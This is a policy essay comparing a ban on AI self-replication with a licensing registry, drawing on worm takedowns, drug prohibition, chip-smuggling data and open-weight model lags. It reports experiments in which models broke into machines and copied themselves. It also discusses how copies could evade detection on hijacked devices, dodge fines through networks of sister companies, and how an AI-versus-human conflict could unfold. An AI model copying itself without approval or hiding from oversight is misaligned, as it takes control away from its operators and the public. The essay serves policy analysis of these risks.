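Takedowns of worms and botnets generally seem weak but not counterproductive. After the McColo takedown, spam returned to its earlier level but did not exceed it in the reported figures, and Emotet came back smaller after its own takedown. Mirai is the main exception. However, these cases provide little evidence about deterrence, because nobody can count the worms that people decided not to release.

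### What a replication ban would add

It is already a crime to tell an AI agent to break into computers and copy itself there. Morris's case suggests that saying the agent spread further than expected would be a poor defence. In Britain, the offences of impairing a computer cover causing an unauthorised act as well as committing one, and the law can apply to someone abroad if the affected computer is in Britain.

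| What happens | Existing law | What a replication ban could add |
|---|---|---|
| A person orders an agent to copy itself onto hacked machines | Already a crime | At most a heavier sentence |
| An agent does so without orders | Unclear, because its operator may have intended nothing unlawful | A duty on the operator to prevent it |
| An agent copies itself onto machines its operator owns or rents, without the operator's approval | Usually no crime | A new offence or duty |
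| An agent does the same with approval | Legal | Nothing, unless the ban also requires human assistance |
| Someone keeps a model that is able to copy itself | Legal without a criminal purpose | A new offence, if the ban covers capability |

A ban would therefore change the law mainly for copies on hardware that somebody owns or rents. The second row is a partial exception, because American and British law both require a person who intended the access or knew that it was unauthorised. When an agent breaks in on its own initiative, as Anthropic's models did during testing, there may be no such person to convict, though victims could perhaps sue the operator for negligence. Legislators could close that gap by making operators responsible for break-ins by their agents, whether or not they also ban copying.

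The history of worms is a much poorer guide to AI systems copying themselves onto machines that their operators own or rent. Worm laws did not prohibit that kind of copying, so we cannot learn from them whether companies would obey a ban, move abroad or hide their copying. Some companies would have legitimate reasons to want the copies, unlike the customers of McColo's botnets.

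## How AI copying differs from drugs

Most of the evidence that a ban can make the banned thing worse comes from bans on alcohol and drugs. Copying an AI system differs from producing or selling these substances, and some of the differences would make a replication ban easier to enforce than drug laws, while others would make it harder.

### Who would want an unapproved copy

Unlike many drugs, AI copies are not addictive. Drug users cut back only a little when prices rise, so a shortage can make dealers richer. A company that wants more AI labour can start more instances itself or permit an agent to do so. Legal copying is therefore an acceptable substitute for unapproved copying, and acceptable substitutes helped the ozone treaty succeed.

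Copying with human approval, the legal substitute for self-copying, becomes less useful if the law demands too much human involvement. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 copies of itself for an hour's work, and a person has to spend 30 seconds approving each one. The approvals would take more than eight hours, so companies would have a good reason to cheat, or to move the work to a country where one person could approve the whole batch at once.

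Criminals and intelligence services would still want unapproved copies, however the ban was worded. Copies running on hijacked machines are cheap labour because somebody else pays for the hardware and electricity. These groups are tiny compared with the drinking public of 1920, but a legal alternative is unlikely to satisfy them.

### The chip chokepoint

The supply of advanced AI chips has a narrower chokepoint than that of any drug. Farmers in several countries can grow coca, but hardly any company can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest patterns. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reports that technology companies trying to expand their computing power consistently name chip manufacturing capacity as the bottleneck.

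American export controls show how well restrictions on AI chips hold up against smuggling. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China to slow Chinese AI development. The controls have nothing to do with AI systems copying themselves, but smugglers face the same obstacles whatever the chips are for.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a newer median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A chip twice as powerful as Nvidia's H100 counts as two H100-equivalents.

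Epoch AI estimated that number in two ways. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations describe as missing or allegedly diverted. Epoch AI allows for false allegations, assumes that about a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, and gets roughly 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each one handles, which gives about 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but the detection rate is a guess based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and the dealer calculation borrows heavily from the CNAS calculation.

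The median estimate of smuggled computing power would be about a third of China's total AI computing power, which is a serious leak, but only about 3% of the world's. Together these shares imply that China had less than a tenth of the world total, even including the smuggled chips. The controls are only part of the reason, since American companies were spending enormous sums on chips anyway. The estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

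The smuggled chips also became more powerful. According to Epoch AI's figures, the average one was equivalent to slightly less than one H100 in 2024 and about 1.7 H100s in 2025. Legal buyers were switching to the same newer chips, so this increase is weak evidence for the iron law of prohibition.

Prosecutors are bringing more chip-smuggling cases. In the largest American case, they accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China. An opinion article in CyberScoop in spring 2026 counted six men charged within three weeks. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in a case involving 130 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*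 describes a more recent arrest. Most of these cases have not reached a verdict.

Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so sellers there have less to fear than drug dealers. In 2024 a New York Times reporter found nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock them. A treaty that China had joined could close those shops, which American law cannot do.

A chokepoint also works only while the government that controls it wants to use it, and American policy has changed direction repeatedly. In May 2025, the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the previous administration's AI export rule, which left a gap that let Chinese companies buy advanced chips through their offices abroad until the department closed it a year later. The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* reports that, according to one industry source who spoke to Reuters, hundreds of thousands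 of chips had gone through the gap by then. Meanwhile, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200, a fairly powerful chip, to China legally.

The newest rule, from 16 November 2026, requires overseas data centres that rent chips to companies from China, Russia and some other countries to identify who is using their machines, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) adds that sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will need new licences, because officials think chips sold there are especially likely to end up elsewhere. Ten days later, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security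 Concerns* (2026) described a CBS News investigation which found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

Tighter control of the chip supply would still limit training much more than copying. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, but a finished model with a trillion parameters, compressed to four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on one server with eight H100s. At that rate, the chips that Epoch AI thinks were smuggled into China could run about 80,000 copies. Drug users also have to keep buying because they use up their supply, whereas chips last for years, so cutting off new supplies does little about the chips already in use.

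A replication ban would therefore have to work mainly through the data centres where the chips run. The November rule is a small step towards that, since an operator that has to know its customers is better placed to notice an unapproved copy.

### Free copies, a few months late

Copying public model weights costs almost nothing, as with pirated music, so a ban is harder to enforce than drug laws. How much harder depends on how soon models that anyone can download gain dangerous abilities.

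*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the delay by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

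Other measurements give longer delays. Epoch AI puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to the tests they can see. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

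Breaking into computers is the most relevant skill for self-copying. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in this skill than in general ability. Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, made working copies in 81% of Palisade's runs. If the same lag holds for replication, open-weight models would have matched it by about August or September. A rule that covered only closed models would then have delayed self-copying at that level by roughly half a year.

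Governments could lengthen the delay by restricting the release of weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

They could also try to stop distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. For a 2024 paper, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, found that distillation has since spread from academic experiments to routine industrial use. Distillation is legal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to build competing models. It cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do,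 and developers still need advanced chips. But it lets them preserve selected skills in a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. The Chinese documents show that distillation is common, which fits either view.

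If distillation is the main cause, American companies could lengthen the lag by finding and closing the accounts that harvest their models' answers, but if it is a minor cause, closing those accounts would barely delay the release of a capable self-copying model that is free to download.

### What would give a copy away

A large operation is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. America's biggest data centres together used 68–99 terawatt-hours in a year, according to a study summarised in Newsroom America's *U.S. Closes Loophole on Chinese Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A site with 100,000 advanced chips needs a grid connection as large as a small city's. One eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Fifteen TV boxes, which could be in fifteen different houses, might draw 75 watts between them.

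Network traffic falls just as steeply with model size. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes security experts who think that moving hundreds of gigabytes of weights through a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. At four bits per parameter, a model with 5 trillion parameters contains as much data as two weeks of non-stop 4K film streaming, while one with 27 billion parameters contains as much as about two hours. If the smaller model were split among 15 devices, each would receive less than a gigabyte, about the size of a large software update.

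Renting a computer also leaves evidence that can help reveal a copy. At $3 an hour for each chip, an eight-chip server costs about $17,500 a month, and somebody has to open the account and pay. That leaves a name and a payment record, even if both are false. A copy on a hijacked household device wouldn't leave these records. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025, Black and colleagues found that leading models were already good at using cloud providers' websites but struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and keep their access.

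Most of the harm from an unapproved AI copy would fall on people other than its operator. They could report it as freely as victims of computer worms can, but they would not always know what to report. A fraud victim may never learn that an AI system carried out the fraud, and someone whose TV box has become slow will probably just buy another. If the copy runs on its operator's own hardware, nobody else has a reason to complain until it does some damage.

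Who is harmed affects whether a ban backfires, as well as how easily violations are detected. Much of the harm from Prohibition fell on drinkers poisoned by contaminated alcohol, and fentanyl killed people who thought they were buying heroin. A ban on unapproved copying would not leave millions of customers dependent on an adulterated product. But a ban on all models capable of copying themselves might cause a similar problem on a smaller scale, if people who had used such models for ordinary work started downloading tampered versions from unofficial sites.

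### Software that looks for its own hosts

Drugs need people to move them, but a capable AI agent could keep looking for machines to copy itself to after its operator had been arrested or lost interest. The Mozi worm survives this way without any intelligence, and Zhou and Freeman expect an AI replicator to also figure out unfamiliar devices on its own.

Punishment can deter drug dealers because they don't want to go to prison. It can also deter the people who build and release an AI system, but there is no reason to expect it to deter the system itself. A self-copying system would also keep going after the business became unprofitable, when a dealer might quit.

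Developers can train a model to refuse to copy itself, a form of control that no drug agency has. Several models in Palisade's experiment declined to copy themselves in many runs. This protection is much weaker for open-weight models, since anyone with the weights and some skill can train the refusals away.

Investigators who caught a copy could also run it repeatedly on an isolated network to study how it searched for machines and reacted to attempts to remove it. If the other copies were identical, the findings would help against all of them. Drug investigators have less of this advantage, because an arrested dealer can stay silent and one dealer's behavior is a poor guide to another's. The advantage would shrink if the AI copies changed their instructions and software as they spread.

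### When one copy may be enough

A drug ban can be useful even if some drugs get through. If police stop half the heroin entering a country, they prevent roughly half the harm. AI copies might do most of their harm through a single disaster, which copies made despite a ban could still cause.

The formula behind the unilateralist's curse also gives the chance that at least one of many independent copies causes a disaster. Suppose a ban cuts the number of copies from 1,000 to 200. If each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster falls from 9.5% to 2%, so the ban removes most of the risk even though 200 copies remain. If each copy's chance is 1 in 100, the overall chance falls only from near certainty to 87%. Reducing it to 2% would require a ban that left only two copies.

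A higher risk per copy therefore makes a ban more worthwhile and much harder to get right. The risks from real copies would also be correlated, because if one copy of a model can cause a disaster, its other copies probably can too. So cutting the number of copies would reduce the risk by less than in the first calculation.

A small AI model that takes twenty minutes to write a reply on a cluster of TV boxes is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, at least for now. The models most likely to cause one are the largest, which are also the easiest to find and to cut off from hardware. Drug enforcement faces the opposite situation, because fentanyl is both the deadliest common opioid and one of the easiest to hide.

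### The differences together

| Difference | Effect on a ban | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Demand: legal copies satisfy most users | Easier to enforce | Crime, espionage, and laws that make approval slow |
| Inputs: very few firms make advanced chips | Easier to enforce | Chips already sold, and models that don't need them |
| Copying cost: almost nothing once weights are public | Harder to enforce | Models whose weights stay secret |
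| Detection: power, traffic and bills | Easier for large operations, harder for small ones | Large copies hidden among lawful ones in a data centre |
| Victims: harm falls on third parties | Easier to enforce | Owners who notice nothing, and copies on the operator's own hardware |
| Agency: software can seek out its own hosts | Harder to enforce | Models trained to refuse, while the training lasts |
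| Severity: one copy may cause a disaster | More worthwhile, but less able to tolerate leaks | Weak models |

Most of the rows depend on the size of the model, so adding them up would be a mistake. A ban on copying large models is a different policy from a ban on copying small ones, even if one law creates both.

### Data centres and household devices

A ban resembles nuclear control for models that need a data centre, because there are few sites to check and those sites depend on equipment from a handful of companies. Nolan also notes that developers can monitor models of this size and shut them down if necessary. Such a model could be spread over household devices only in theory. A 5-trillion-parameter model would need at least 625 TV boxes with 4 gigabytes each, and it would probably run far too slowly to be useful.

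Nuclear inspectors can treat missing plutonium as a warning, whatever the reason. But an AI inspector who finds a warehouse full of chips learns very little, because the same chips run chatbots and weather forecasts. Inspectors would need to know which programs were running and who authorized them, which is much more intrusive to check.

A ban on the copying of small models that run on ordinary devices would resemble the campaign against piracy. The model files are public and the machines that can run them are everywhere, so the authorities could make copying less convenient but could not stop it. The ban might achieve little, but it would have few ways to backfire if it covered only unapproved copying. Securing the devices would probably do more good than banning the copying.

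The boundary between the two cases moves as small models improve. If the memory needed for a given level of ability halves every *T* years, a model that now needs *M* gigabytes will fit on a device with *D* gigabytes after

*T* × log₂(*M* / *D*) years

Nobody has measured *T* for self-copying, so the table gives two possibilities for a model that needs 500 gigabytes today.

| Device | Memory | If memory needs halve every 6 months | If they halve every year |
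|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming computer | 24 GB | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| Laptop | 16 GB | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| TV box | 4 GB | 3.5 years | 7 years |

Progress could be faster than that. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that outdid a much larger predecessor in Palisade's experiment would already fit on a gaming computer if compressed to four bits per parameter, though the compression might damage its skills too much.

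Chip controls may be speeding this up, because Chinese developers who cannot buy enough advanced chips have an extra reason to distil large models into small ones, which the controls cannot reach. This is the nearest thing in AI to the iron law of prohibition, but the effect is hard to separate from ordinary commercial motives. According to AsiaOne, Beijing also encourages distillation because it makes AI cheaper for Chinese factories, and that reason would remain without the controls.

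Yudkowsky and Soares worry about the day when people can train powerful AI on consumer hardware. A replication ban would become hard to enforce well before then, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it.

A model that becomes small enough to run on a TV box may be less dangerous there than it was in a data centre. The hacking skills of today's best models should be less useful in five years if defenders have used better models to fix the flaws those skills exploit. But the fixes only work if somebody installs them, and many cheap household devices never receive an update after they are sold.

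## Licensed and registered copying as an alternative to a ban

A government could allow AI systems to copy themselves as long as a person or firm registers the copies and takes responsibility for them. Lawful operators would then have a reason to operate openly rather than stop or hide. No country seems to license copying this way yet, but researchers have designed most of the parts of such a system, usually for AI agents in general.

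### How a licence would work

Suppose a delivery company wants its planning agent to start up to 500 copies of itself on busy days. The process might go like this:

1. The company applies for a licence. It names the model, the purpose, the cloud firm that will run the copies and a person who will answer for them.
2. The registry checks the company's identity and grants a limit of 500 copies at a time.
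3. Whenever the agent starts a copy, its software requests an ID for that copy. The registry refuses the request if 500 are already running.
4. The cloud firm checks the ID before it runs the copy.
5. If a copy misbehaves, anyone affected can report its ID. The company or the cloud firm then shuts it down, along with any copies it has made.
6. The company pays for the damage, probably through compulsory insurance.

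A registry entry would need to hold at least the following:

| Item | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version and a fingerprint of the weights file | Shows which copies share a flaw |
| Owner | The delivery company and a named director | Gives victims someone to sue |
| Host | A cloud firm and the location of its servers | Shows where the copy is running |
| Limit | 500 copies at a time | Makes unexpected growth visible |
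| Parent | The ID of the agent that made the copy | Lets investigators trace a chain of copies |
| Shutdown contact | A phone line staffed day and night | Saves time in an emergency |

The idea of giving every running copy its own ID comes from *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one plane and leads to its maintenance history. The IDs would also link each AI system to the one that created it and to any systems it created.

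In one of their scenarios, a scammer's agent creates several sub-agents to make phone calls, and the phone company stores each sub-agent's ID. Police can then trace one call back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues admit that police could often do the same with internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time.

Operators could also cheat by altering an ID, forging one or attaching a genuine one to a different system. Digital signatures make forgery difficult, but they cannot stop an owner from lending out a valid ID. Exact copies are a particular problem because licensed and unlicensed copies have the same weights-file fingerprint. To catch the unlicensed copy, the registry would have to notice two hosts checking the same ID at once, but a copy running on a hijacked TV box would never check its ID.

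Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that an ID could reveal the owner's name only to authorised parties, as with car number plates. They also warn that certification can attract untrustworthy applicants. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often checked nothing, and a 2009 study found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified sites. A registry that accepted every application might likewise appeal most to operators who needed to look respectable.

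Cloud firms would do much of the checking. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts the rules that make banks identify their customers. Cloud firms would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and the home addresses of the people who ultimately own or control the customer. They would also ask what the computing power was for, watch for use that did not match the stated purpose, and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim mention self-replication only in a footnote, where they say that checking that a customer is a legitimate legal entity should stop a rogue AI system from obtaining computing power.

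Their scheme would miss most copying because they designed it for the training of frontier models. They suggest it could apply from roughly the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, which outside researchers put at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A server with eight H100 chips can run a copy of a very large model but would take about 80 years at full speed to reach that total, so a copying licence would need checks on far smaller customers.

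Banks' experience suggests that this would be expensive and slow to take effect. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion preventing financial crime in 2022. Banks largely ignored their reporting duties for more than a decade, until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Customers also split large payments to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, and an operator could similarly spread copies among several cloud firms.

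Once investigators have linked a copy to its owner, a court still has to decide who pays for any harm it caused. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* that, since January 2026, California has barred people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm on its own. A licence could go further and impose strict liability, so that the owner pays even when not at fault. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn in *Law at the Speed of AI* that strict liability could discourage the use of AI agents unless owners have a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

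Someone also has to compensate the victims of unregistered copies. In Britain, motor insurers pay into a fund for people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar fund for AI would compensate them, but licensed operators would pay for the damage that unlicensed ones caused.

### When registering is worth the cost

An operator who cares only about money will register if

cost of a licence ≤ chance of a penalty × size of the penalty + value of legal access

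A licensed operator can rent cloud servers, take payments and enforce contracts in court. Suppose this legal access is worth $4,000, and an unregistered operator has a 5% chance of a $50,000 fine. The expected fine is $2,500, so a licence is worth $6,500 to the operator. If a licence cost $8,000, the operator would do better to stay unregistered. To make a licence worth buying at that price, the government would have to raise the chance of a fine to 8%, raise the fine to $80,000 or make legal access worth $5,500.

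The cost of a licence includes the fee, paperwork, delay, insurance and any damages that the operator could have escaped by staying anonymous. If those damages average $3,000, the other costs can total no more than $3,500.

Registration can become more attractive as more operators register. Suppose there are 1,000 operators, and the authorities can catch and fine 50 unregistered ones a year. If nobody registers, each has a 5% chance of a fine. If 900 register, the chance for each of the other 100 rises to 50%, and a licence is worth up to $29,000. Nobody would buy an $8,000 licence at first, but it would be worth buying once 375 operators had registered for some other reason. A government might therefore want to start with a very low fee, provided that investigators can quickly tell registered copies from unregistered ones.

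A criminal who runs copies on hijacked machines gains little from legal access, and registering would identify them to the police, so even a very low fee would be unlikely to persuade them to apply. Licensing would help against criminals mainly by leaving investigators with fewer unlicensed copies to examine.

### Prescribed heroin, decriminalised drugs and legal cannabis

Drug policy offers some evidence on whether people use a legal alternative when they have one. Several governments have tried harm reduction, which means accepting some drug use and trying to make it less dangerous.

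In 1994 Switzerland began prescribing heroin to long-term users whom other treatments had failed. Patients inject it at a clinic under supervision. In a trial in Geneva, Perneger and colleagues (1998) randomly assigned 51 users to this programme or to other treatment. Six months later, one person in the heroin group still used street heroin daily, compared with ten in the other group. The advantage was smaller in a German trial of 1,015 patients, where illicit drug use fell in 69% of those who received heroin and 55% of those who received methadone, a substitute opioid.

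The programme could also affect the illegal market, because a small share of users consumed much of the heroin. Killias and Aebi (2000) estimated that about 3,000 heavy users, 10–15% of Swiss heroin users, might account for 30–60% of consumption. Many of them also sold drugs. In Zurich, Nordt and Stohler (2006) found that the number of people starting to use heroin fell from 850 in 1990 to 150 in 2002. That fall began before the programme, so prescribed heroin cannot explain its start. Methadone also reached many more people than prescribed heroin did.

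Swiss clinics drew heavy users away from dealers by giving them the drug they wanted. A registry could draw operators away from the black market only if their uses were lawful, because no government would license AI copying for fraud.

Portugal decriminalised the possession of small amounts of all drugs in 2001. People the police find with up to ten days' supply go before a panel that can refer them to treatment. New HIV diagnoses among drug users fell from 1,016 in 2001 to 56 in 2012. But the number of people in treatment also grew, from about 24,000 in 1998 to 39,000 in 2008, so the new law was only part of the change.

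Portugal's drug policy is a better model for an amnesty than for a licence, because selling drugs remained a crime. A replication law could spare operators from prosecution if they quickly reported an escaped copy. Without that protection, fear of punishment might lead them to keep quiet while the copy spread.

Oregon also decriminalised possession, in February 2021. Police could issue a $100 ticket, which the person could cancel by calling a hotline for a health screening. A state audit found that the hotline received 119 calls in its first 15 months. The licensing condition would predict so few calls, since people who neither called nor paid faced no further penalty.

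Oregon made drug possession a crime again in September 2024, after overdose deaths and public drug use rose. Researchers disagree about whether decriminalisation caused the increase in deaths. Spencer (2023) attributed 182 additional deaths to it in 2021. Zoorob and colleagues (2024) found no effect after accounting for the arrival of fentanyl, which spread through Oregon's drug supply at about the same time.

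Legal cannabis is the closest parallel to licensed copying, because governments license the suppliers. California's legal shops opened in 2018, but a report for the state's cannabis regulator estimated that about 60% of the cannabis people consumed there in 2024 still came from unlicensed sources. Unlicensed growers produced about 11.4 million pounds that year and licensed ones 1.4 million. Much of the illegal crop went to other states.

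Canada did better than California. In Health Canada's annual survey, the share of cannabis users who usually bought from a legal shop or website rose from 37% in 2019 to more than 70% in 2023. The gap between the two places is only approximate, because California's figure is a share of cannabis rather than of users, but Canada's illegal market clearly shrank.

Price and convenience probably explain much of the difference. Legal cannabis in Canada cost about $10 a gram in late 2019, when illegal cannabis cost less than $6, but legal prices then fell. Ontario allowed only 25 shops in April 2019 and later had more than 1,500. In California, licensed sellers pay state and local taxes that illegal ones avoid, and more than half of cities and counties do not allow cannabis shops. Canada also legalised cannabis nationally, whereas Californian growers can still supply states where it is illegal.

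An AI copying licence could fail in the same ways as California's cannabis licences. If approval took weeks, or if only some countries offered licences, operators with lawful uses might not bother to apply.

### A copy with no owner

A system that copies itself without an owner will not apply for a licence. Supporters of registration mostly reply that such a system would have trouble doing anything useful without a licence.

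*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company that humans own and AI systems run. A public registry would list each company's owners and the digital keys that prove an agent acts for the company. The registry could also show what each agent may do, such as spend up to $10,000. Agents would need to present these credentials in important transactions, and businesses that failed to check them could share liability for any harm.

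Arbel and colleagues think registration would eventually have to be mandatory. Businesses might demand credentials from the agents they deal with, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to ask for them. Some sellers would also rather not know who their customers are.

Under this system, an agent that secretly copied its weights would gain little. The copy would do nothing until someone ran it, and sellers of computing power would prefer customers they could sue. Copies inside the company would have to share its budget, so each new copy would leave less money for the others.

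This argument is fairly convincing for a large model that needs rented servers. But a small model running on hijacked household devices doesn't need to rent any, so registration would miss it just as a ban would.

Courts could still pursue whoever released the system. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) considers an imaginary ownerless system called Orphan. The paper argues that Orphan could not set up a company under existing rules without legal persons to oversee it, and that strict liability could make its developer pay for the harm it caused. But the victims would first have to find the developer.

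In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) make the more radical proposal of letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Their argument concerns future systems that are at least as capable as humans and have different goals from ours. Such a system would already expect its owner to switch it off or reprogram it, so threatening further punishment would do little to deter it.

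They describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, with the humans' payoff first.

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI stays peaceful, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by staying peaceful. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by fighting back and 0 by doing nothing. The AI faces the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1, although both would have preferred peace.

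Salib and Goldstein rely on ordinary trade rather than a contract not to attack, which nobody would be left to enforce after a successful attack. Humans might, for example, trade computing power for a cure for a disease. If years of such trade added 4 to each side's payoff from peace, both would get 7 by staying peaceful, and attacking a peaceful partner would still bring only 5.

With these numbers, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. Each side also has to believe that the other will keep its promises and continue to have something worth buying.

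Applied to copying, the proposal would let an AI system earn money and pay for registered copies, and the system could lose its property if it broke the rules. These incentives might influence a system with long-term plans of its own, but they have little relevance to the self-copying in current experiments, where people told the agents what to do. Chesterman (2026) argues in *From Slaves to Synths?* that neither accountability nor moral worth is yet a sufficient reason to make AI systems legal persons.

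### Companies that copy themselves

A fine deters an AI system only if it takes away something the system needs. If the system's copies share the same goals but keep their money in separate companies, a fine can take everything one copy has while the others keep pursuing those goals.

Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute examine this danger in a December 2026 paper on what they call machine corporations. Markovic describes their main scenario, in which thousands of AI-run companies register in the Marshall Islands and do business in America or Europe. A court can fine or dissolve such a company but cannot imprison the software that runs it. When regulators pursue one company, the group challenges them in court, moves its assets to sister companies and sets up new companies.

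Suppose such a company can make $300,000 by breaking the law, with a 40% chance that a court will dissolve it and seize its assets of $1 million. The expected loss is $400,000, so obeying the law pays better. If the company can move 90% of its assets to a sister company before the court acts, the expected loss falls to $40,000 and the crime becomes profitable, though a human manager would also have to consider prison.

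Arbel and colleagues expect a company to give an AI system assets it could lose, while Hoel and Aguirre fear that the system will use the company to hide. Both could be right, depending on how easily assets can move between companies. Arbel and colleagues would also require identifiable human owners, but Hoel and Aguirre want at least one person to have real control over each company and responsibility for what it does. They also want a national registry that ties every agent to a human supervisor, and a ban on AI reasoning that people cannot read.

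Lawmakers are already considering AI-run companies. A draft bill in Delaware that would let AI agents manage companies has cleared a legislative subcommittee. Argentina's government has proposed what it calls non-human corporations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* that the bill would still require a human legal representative and a human founder with unlimited liability.

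The required human could be someone paid to sign the papers, a problem Hoel and Aguirre admit they have not solved. Shell companies cause the same problem in banking. The United States began requiring companies to report their real owners in January 2024, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025.

A copying licence would have to limit the total number of copies run by each ultimate owner. If the limit were instead 500 copies per company, one owner could set up 100 companies and run 50,000 copies.

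### More copies, and larger firms

A registry might make copying respectable and so increase it. Canada legalised cannabis in 2018, and the share of people using it rose from 22% that year to 26% in 2023, although use had already been rising before legalisation.

A licence regime can allow more copies than a ban and still result in less harm. Suppose a strict ban would leave 200 unlawful copies, each doing one unit of harm. A licence regime leaves only 100 of those, because some operators register instead of hiding, but adds 5,000 registered copies. The licence regime is then safer if each registered copy does less than 0.02 units of harm. At 0.01 units per registered copy, total harm is 150 units, compared with 200 under the ban. At 0.03, it rises to 250. This comparison leaves out the useful work that registered copies do.

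Registered copies of one model would also share its flaws, so a single fault could affect thousands of them at once. A registry would at least show where they were. Aviation regulators could ground every Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 because they knew which planes were affected. AI is less ready for this kind of response. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour by agents as less mature than the protocols agents use to communicate.

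A fixed licence fee would favour large firms. A $6,500 licence adds $1,300 to the cost of each copy for someone who runs five, but only 65 cents for a company that runs 10,000. Egan and Heim could largely avoid this problem because few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, while almost anyone can run a small one.

A government could charge by the number of copies or exempt small operators. An exemption would tempt people to split their copies among several accounts, as bank customers did with large payments. It would also be risky because an outbreak of self-copying software can start with one copy. Free, automatic registration for small operators would probably be safer because it would keep their copies visible.

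### How a licence compares with a rule requiring consent

Licensing and banning overlap more than the debate suggests. A licence has no force unless the law punishes unlicensed copying, so a licensing regime includes a ban. A rule that forbids copying without human approval needs proof that a person approved. The simplest proof is a record of who approved which copies, on which machines and for how long. That record becomes a registry if cloud firms have to check it before they run a copy.

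| Situation | Rule requiring the owner's consent | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| The owner approves the copies and registers them | Legal | Legal |
| The owner approves them but does not register them | Legal | Illegal |
| The agent copies itself without approval | Illegal | Illegal |
| The owner approves, but the state refuses a licence | Legal | Illegal |

The two policies differ mainly in who decides whether a copy may be made. Under a consent rule the owner decides, and the state steps in only if something goes wrong. A licence lets the state refuse in advance or limit the number of copies. This difference mostly disappears if the registry accepts every identifiable applicant.

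Licensing differs more from a ban that requires human assistance as well as consent, as the Beijing scientists demanded, or one that covers any system able to copy itself, whether or not it does. It is a real alternative to either kind of ban. If a ban covers only unapproved copying, licensing is mostly a way of enforcing the same rule.
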